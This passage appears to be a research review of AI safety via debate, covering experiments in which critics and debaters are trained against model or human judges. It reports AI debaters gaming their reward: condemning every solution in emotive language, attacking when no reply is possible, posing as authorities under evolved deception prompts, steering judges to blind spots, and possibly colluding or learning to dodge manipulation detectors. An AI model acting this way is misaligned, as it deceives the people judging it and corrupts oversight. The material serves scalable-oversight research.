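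Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic exploited the judge while the solutions kept getting better. Qwen3-30B solved competition mathematics problems and criticised the solutions, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. The solver's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training and ended higher with a critic than without one, though lower than with an answer key. But when the debate had four turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed at first and attacked only in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

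Accuracy can rise under these conditions because training compares solutions with each other. In the example with four solutions, suppose the critic's attacks leave each correct solution with two votes and each wrong one with none. The judge then rejects all four and is wrong about the two correct ones. But training still makes the correct solutions more likely, because they earn 0.25 while the average reward is 0.125. Accuracy suffers only when the attacks work equally well on correct and wrong solutions, or better on the correct ones. This may be what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

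The starting points also differed. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why it was given only a short space for reasoning. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit. Wells and colleagues also used a single random seed and regard their runs as an illustration.

### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

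Training is expensive and its results depend on many settings, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers could then simulate a stronger debater by drawing several of its texts at random and keeping the one that scored best. For example, keeping the best of ten draws from a pool of 50 raises the chance of getting one of the top five from 10% to about 65%.

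Without a critic, choosing solutions by the judge's score lowered accuracy on programming problems, even though the chosen solutions won more often. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the harm from exploiting the judge on programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. A reply from the solver helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where giving the solver more room to think worked better than debate.

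Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference. A critic that only followed its prompt did as well as one chosen for its success with the judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that untrained critics helped. When they varied the judge's size and prompt, its macro-F1 stayed within 0.014 after a debate but varied much more after a single adviser's case.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that, in preliminary runs, training Alice against a frozen critic did no better than training her alone. They conclude that Bob has to learn along with her. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that selection can only choose among solutions the model would already write, while training can teach the model to use a trick that works on one question on all of them. A frozen critic may then become as easy to exploit as a frozen judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge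 that their method can't capture this. They also used only 28 questions in their main experiment, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, a 2026 paper presented at an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. They used reading-comprehension questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, decided whether the final subclaims were true. Bob learned to bring his probabilities closer to these decisions. Alice earned rewards for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

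Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate he gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to one half, although he had the whole passage. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative or near zero. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so even a correct ruling on one of them revealed little about the original answer.

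Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what this kind of training can learn, and that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support the second claim. They found that training had barely moved the smallest model's Alice from her starting point, so her behavior can't show where her incentives would eventually lead. The models were small and the debates shallow, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

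Guan and Hou's experiment shows that prover-estimator debate needs debaters who can already break an argument into relevant parts and estimate probabilities reasonably well. Their models rarely produced a debate worth rewarding, and they never became good enough to test whether the protocol can stop an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues' model, by contrast, could solve nearly two thirds of its problems before training, so the judge had many correct solutions to reward from the start.

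## What a debate training signal should measure

Training on votes pushes a debater to win more debates, and it can win more even as the judge gets worse at picking the right answer. Suppose a debater meets a fixed opponent in 200 debates and has the right answer in half of them. The invented figures below compare its results before and after further training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when right | 70% | 80% |
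| Wins when wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Overall win rate | 50% | 70% |
| Advantage of being right | 40 points | 20 points |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 60% |
| Share of its wins in which it was right | 70% | 57% |

The debater now defends true answers a little better and false answers much better. The advantage of being right has halved, and the judge reaches the wrong verdict in 80 debates instead of 60. The training still looks like a success because the debater's win rate has gone up by 20 points. A developer without an answer key would see only the win rate, and in self-play even that would stay at 50%.

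With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of correct verdicts is 50% plus half the advantage of being right. That share is 70% before training and 60% after. Rewarding the debater for correct verdicts would therefore be the same as rewarding it for widening that advantage, which is what the developer wants. But this reward requires an answer key, and a debater can still earn it without arguing well.

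### Five signals compared

| Signal | What it pays for | Information needed | How to score well without the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Winning the judge's vote | A judge | Exploit the judge's mistakes |
| Agreement with ground truth | Giving the right answer | An answer key | Reach the answer by bad reasoning, or memorise it |
| Convincing the judge of the correct verdict | Leaving the judge with the right answer | An answer key and a judge | Trick the judge into believing the truth |
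| Quality of the argument's steps | Steps that survive checking | A reliable check on each step | Offer true but irrelevant steps, or hide one error among many |
| Penalty for manipulation | Avoiding the tactics that a detector flags | A detector, and a definition of manipulation | Switch to tactics that the detector misses |

The verdict is the only one of these that works on any question a judge can read. Developers can change how they collect it, for instance by asking for a comparison. People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to rate one by itself, and Kovařík's *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* gives this as one reason for having two AIs. Kenton and colleagues tried comparisons without a critic. They showed the judge two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the solution it preferred and 0 to the other, hoping that a correct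 solution would make a wrong one easier to recognise. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge that voted on single solutions, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

If a debater is rewarded for agreeing with ground truth, the judge plays no part in the reward and the debater has no reason to explain its answer. It gets full marks for writing "704" whether or not it shows why the answer is 704. This is acceptable if the developer only wants answers, but it is a poor way to train a debater whose arguments a judge will later have to rely on.

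Rewarding the quality of the steps would address this, but someone has to check them. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid checking every step by rewarding Alice for showing that Bob has misjudged one. Kenton and colleagues tried a much simpler method, in which Alice wrote numbered steps of limited length that the judge could check one at a time, and was penalised for breaking the format. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still voted on her final answer, so the experiment tested making steps easier to check but did not test rewarding good ones.

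### Rewarding a critic with an answer key

Kenton and colleagues never used the answer key for Bob's reward in their main experiment. They wondered whether his reward stopped rising early because he couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, they froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the key in two ways.

In one version, B-judge, Bob said whether Alice's solution was correct and earned a reward when his verdict matched the answer key. He learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems he hadn't practised. In the other, B-convince, Bob wrote to the frozen judge and earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. His reward in this version rose only slowly.

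The B-judge result shows that the model could learn to recognise most wrong solutions, so a lack of mathematical ability was probably not the only reason Bob nitpicked in the main experiment. His reward there went up whenever Alice lost votes, so he gained little from being able to recognise her correct solutions.

The B-convince result is harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give Bob a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict, but they didn't investigate further. The two versions also have different maximum rewards. Suppose the judge's verdicts on 80 of 100 solutions are fixed before it reads Bob's text, and 15 of those verdicts are wrong. Bob can influence only the other 20, so he can earn at most 85% however well he argues, while a perfect classifier earns 100%. Kenton and colleagues say that the two rewards aren't directly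 comparable.

The experiment therefore shows that knowing the truth and getting a particular judge to accept it are different skills, and that the second was slower to train in this set-up. It doesn't show that rewarding the correct verdict is a mistake. It also doesn't show which Bob would have been more useful, because Alice was frozen and couldn't learn from either. Kenton and colleagues didn't read these transcripts in detail, so nobody knows whether the B-convince critic persuaded the judge with good arguments. A critic who wins votes for the truth by sounding authoritative gets the same reward as one who finds the mistake.

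### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the verdict with ground truth more directly in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They evolved the prompts that tell a debater how to argue and left the models' parameters unchanged.

The researchers began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, flattery, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt in the rationality family was "You use logical deduction to win debates", and one in the deception family was "You lie". Debaters using these prompts argued about stories that the judge couldn't see. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write new prompts based on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations with three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, which served as debater, judge and prompt writer.

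Under the persuasion objective, each prompt competed alone and survived by winning debates, whether or not its answer was correct. Under the truth objective, prompts competed in pairs. The two debaters still argued for opposite answers, but the pair survived if the judge reached the correct answer.

The researchers then took the 15 best prompts or pairs and compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection with its accuracy on new ones. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with persuasion before the slash and truth after it. A positive number means the judge did worse on the new questions.

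| Questions used for selection | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion did better on this measure in ten of the twelve comparisons. Reedi's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, counts eight as statistically significant. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competing to persuade develops reasoning that transfers better to new questions, because a debater has to give reasons, not just an answer.

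Luck in selecting prompts would explain the figures at least as well. Only the truth objective selected for accuracy on the training questions. A pair of prompts that leads the judge to the right answer 70% of the time has a 34% chance of getting all three training questions right. Picking the pairs with the best scores therefore picks many lucky ones, and their accuracy falls on new questions. The persuasion objective doesn't select for accuracy, so it doesn't cause this fall. Luck would also explain why the difference is mostly small with 100 questions, where it matters less. The confidence intervals can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the 15 winners and not the few questions.

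The persuasion and truth runs also differed in more than their objective. The persuasion runs evolved single prompts, while the truth runs evolved pairs. The instructions for writing new prompts called for persuasiveness in the persuasion runs and truth-seeking in the truth runs.

A model's performance can drop only slightly on new questions and still be poor. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with an answer key had the larger drop but still solved more of the new problems. Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or exceeded truth in accuracy on new questions. This result is more useful than the size of the drop, and it agrees with earlier evidence that more persuasive debaters can help a judge who hasn't read the story.

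In the run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. By then, the evolved deception prompts in one of the runs told debaters to pose as the leading authority and stress how many experts agreed with them. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective, because it can reward deceptive strategies. They suggest adding truth as an objective where labels exist.

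### Measuring manipulation separately from correctness

To penalise manipulation, we need a way to recognise it that doesn't depend on who was right. One approach is to give the same tactic to each side in turn. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with AI debates about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Different versions added length, added jargon, contained a fallacy or played on anchoring, people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive.

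Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics moved their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Unlike a vote count, this design can show whether a tactic works regardless of the evidence. Such a tactic helps an accuser equally whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. A developer could apply the same test without an answer key by having a model argue both sides of a question, with and without a given tactic. The results would need careful interpretation, because clear writing may also help both sides, and a developer wouldn't want to penalise it.

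The study is probably better evidence about judges than about debate. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the tactic. They also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The debaters used these tactics because they were instructed to, and the experiment can't show how often training would produce them.

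Labelling manipulation by hand looks unpromising. Only 88 people, about 30% of those who read a manipulated debate, correctly identified the side using a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a tactic may protect a judge, but a penalty based on such reports would miss most tactics, and a debater would learn to use the ones people miss.

### Should one side's gain be the other's loss?

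If one debater is penalized and nobody receives the lost points, the rewards no longer add up to a constant. Giving the points to the opponent would keep the total constant, but it would also give the opponent an incentive to make false accusations. Kovařík and Abram Demski, another writer on AI alignment, disagree about whether a constant total matters.

Kovařík thinks it is essential that debate be zero-sum. He sees the second AI as a tool for finding flaws in the first one's answer, so anything that makes it keep quiet about a flaw defeats the purpose. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched and one notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning the flaw has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, but if the judge can follow, it raises that debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win to each side, mentioning the flaw is worth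 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 50% = 54.5%, which is better than 50%. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, it is worth only 49.5%, and the debater does better to say nothing.

Kovařík objects that penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate, or rewarding both for good answers, gives them a shared interest, which they may protect by not pointing out each other's mistakes. Either rule might still improve an ordinary discussion between people.

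Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also treats debate as a search for flaws but reaches the opposite conclusion. The judge scores each turn. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive objection to the previous statement, the debater who made that statement loses 2, and a debater who concedes scores 0.

In Demski's example, a person has found $100, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other replies that the person may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, and the second AI concedes, so both finish on −1.

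The unequal scores are meant to make conceding better than lying. Suppose a debater can fool the judge with a false objection, and the opponent will expose it unless the debate ends first, which happens 10% of the time. The lie gains 1 point at once and has a 90% chance of a later loss. If the loss were also 1 point, the lie would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average, so the debater would keep lying in the hope that the debate ends before the opponent replies. Raising both the gain and the loss to 2 would only double that average. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the lie is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the debater should concede.

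This works only if opponents expose more than half of all lies. If they expose 40%, a lie is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so debaters again gain by lying. The scores also create the shared interest that Kovařík warned about. In the example, both AIs would have scored 0 if nobody had objected to the kitten. Demski acknowledges that when any argument can attract a convincing false objection, the game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other but both do better if neither does. A cautious debater would then resign early whether or not it was right. Even honest debaters would concede so quickly that they would get little practice in exposing lies.

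Another benefit, according to Demski, is that developers could penalise every lie if they had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network. In ordinary debate, this penalty would stop one side from playing, because that side is supposed to lie. But this problem comes from requiring the debaters to defend different answers. In the original game, both may give the true answer, and the rewards are still zero-sum.

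After a discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski added a note conceding that the essay gives little argument for non-zero-sum scores. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one, whether or not the scores are zero-sum. That leaves only the proposal to score turn by turn, which would teach debaters to answer the statement in front of them instead of planning several moves ahead. Kovařík has the better argument about signals based on the final verdict.

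However, zero-sum rewards don't guarantee that the debaters will have opposed goals. One reader of Kovařík's essay imagined a judge who picks the winner by pressing a button. One AI might learn to want a finger on its button, and the other might learn to want no current in the wire. Both could get what they want by disconnecting the wire. Kovařík replied that this problem isn't specific to debate, and that copies of the same model would probably learn the same goal.

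### What to tell the judge

The verdict also depends on the question the judge is answering, so different instructions reward different debaters. Irving and colleagues suggested rewarding the most useful true statement, while Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on Alice's final answer. Demski asks the judge to assess each statement assuming that nobody will refute it later.

In the debate about counting primes, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, and after four rounds of halving the judge discovers that she has called 15 prime. Suppose the judge has been told to choose whichever total now seems more likely. The judge has learned that 15 isn't prime, but this is little evidence of how many primes there are up to 16. Alice's mistake counts against her total only if the judge also assumes that she would have avoided it had her total been right. A judge who only weighs the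 evidence may therefore fail to punish the error that the debate was designed to expose.

A rule that the first debater caught in a false statement loses would fix this, but it would also reward saying as little as possible. Alice could state her total and refuse to split it, and Bob would have nothing to disprove. The rules would have to require her to give the totals for both halves.

A judge who accepts every unchallenged statement rewards whoever speaks last. It is better to instruct the judge to accept an unchallenged statement only as far as its author could have defended it in the remaining turns. If Bob doesn't challenge one of Alice's totals, his silence is good evidence that he couldn't refute it when ten turns remain, but no evidence when none do. Even this instruction assumes competent debaters. Early in training, Bob may say nothing because he hasn't noticed a mistake in the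 total, and a judge who trusts his silence will reward Alice for the mistake.

The best instruction to the judge about how far to trust the debaters' arguments may change as the debaters improve. Trusting them too early reinforces errors, but debaters have no reason to build long arguments for a judge who distrusts everything.

Judges may also need help deciding what to look at. In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose explanations concentrated on physical evidence identified the culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better detectives may look for physical evidence anyway, so this doesn't prove that telling everyone to do so would help. The researchers propose that judges use a checklist before deciding, covering whether evidence supports each claim, whether the reasoning is valid and whether each side has answered the objections. Similar lists have made court decisions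 more consistent, but Liu and colleagues didn't test one. A checklist also shows debaters what to imitate, so a trained debater might learn to mention physical evidence in every speech.

People in the study were also right more often when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when that side spoke second (41%). Each of the four stories always had the same side speaking first, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order. Running every debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts would remove such a difference whatever its cause.

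### When a judge is wrong in the same way every time

No instruction will make a judge reliable on every question, and debaters can exploit the judge's systematic errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, Irving asks whether the rules of debate could allow for these errors when nobody knows where they occur.

The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly. Irving calls this share ε and measures it over some defined distribution of questions. Alice argues for a claim, Bob argues against it, and Bob gets a special power:

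1. He chooses a rule that picks out questions on which to overrule the judge.
2. The rule may cover no more than a share ε of the distribution.
3. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob supplies the judge's answer himself.

Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors in the worst possible places. Suppose her case rests on 50 judgements and Bob may overrule five of them. If she needs a simple majority and 40 judgements favour her, she still has 35 and wins. If she needs all 50, she loses even when all 50 favour her. Like the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, the protocol loses some true answers in order to reject false ones.

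The effect of the limit depends on which questions count towards it. If the distribution covers a million ordinary questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule 10,000 of them, including all 50 on which Alice's case rests. A reader of the post objected that Bob could then block nearly any argument that Alice couldn't prove outright. Irving raises the related concern that even if people are right about 99% of ordinary questions, trained debaters may steer them towards strange ones that they usually get wrong. Developers can observe which questions debates produce, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

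Bob also can't write out a rule covering millions of questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample would show whether he overrules too often. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving hasn't found a way to avoid this.

When asked how to choose ε, UK AISI suggested two methods. Larger teams of experts with more time could answer a sample of the questions, to estimate roughly how often ordinary judges go wrong. Or developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. The second method bases ε on the system's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

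A more familiar remedy is to use several judges. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial solution. A jury helps when its members make different mistakes, but can make matters worse when they share a bias. The table shows both effects under majority voting, assuming that jurors decide independently and each has the same chance of being right on a given question.

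| Each juror's chance of being right | One juror | Three jurors | Seven jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 29% |

If most people find a false answer more plausible than the true one, a jury of seven is more likely to choose it than a single juror is. A debater rewarded for votes will learn to seek out such questions, and the larger jury raises the debater's chance of winning with the false answer from 60% to 71%. Choosing jurors who differ from one another should reduce the number of these questions, but the debater will learn to seek out those that remain.

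Carro and colleagues describe their experiments with groups of judges as a first test of this proposal, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata set out in a 2026 paper. Voting helped human judges, but larger panels of identical AI judges brought no reliable benefit. The debaters had to defend statements the experimenters had written, so they couldn't choose which question to lead the judges to. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average performance, while the proposal is about the worst claims a debater could reach.

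### Keeping the checks out of the reward

Every signal in the comparison can fail in a known way, so developers need other measures to detect the failure. A small set of questions with known answers is enough to track the advantage of being right, or the correlation between verdicts and correctness that Kenton and colleagues used. These measures are useful because the debaters aren't trained to improve them. If a developer added the detector's score to the reward, for example, a low score would no longer show that manipulation was rare, because the debaters might only have learned to avoid detection.

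Using a check to choose between models also weakens the check, though more slowly than training on it does. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a debater that each lead the judge to the right answer 70% of the time, and tests each version on a different set of 100 questions. The best one will score about 79% by luck. The developer needs another set of questions, used only once, to find out that this version is no better than the rest.

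Developers can run some checks on a judge without knowing the correct answers. They can reverse the speaking order, have both sides use the same tactic, or have the model defend each answer in turn and see whether the judge picks the same answer both times or sides with the model both times. These checks can reveal a judge who is swayed by irrelevant factors, but a judge with a firm false belief would pass them. To detect such beliefs, developers could take a random sample of finished debates and have several experts investigate the questions for days, reading the debaters' arguments only after reaching their own answers.
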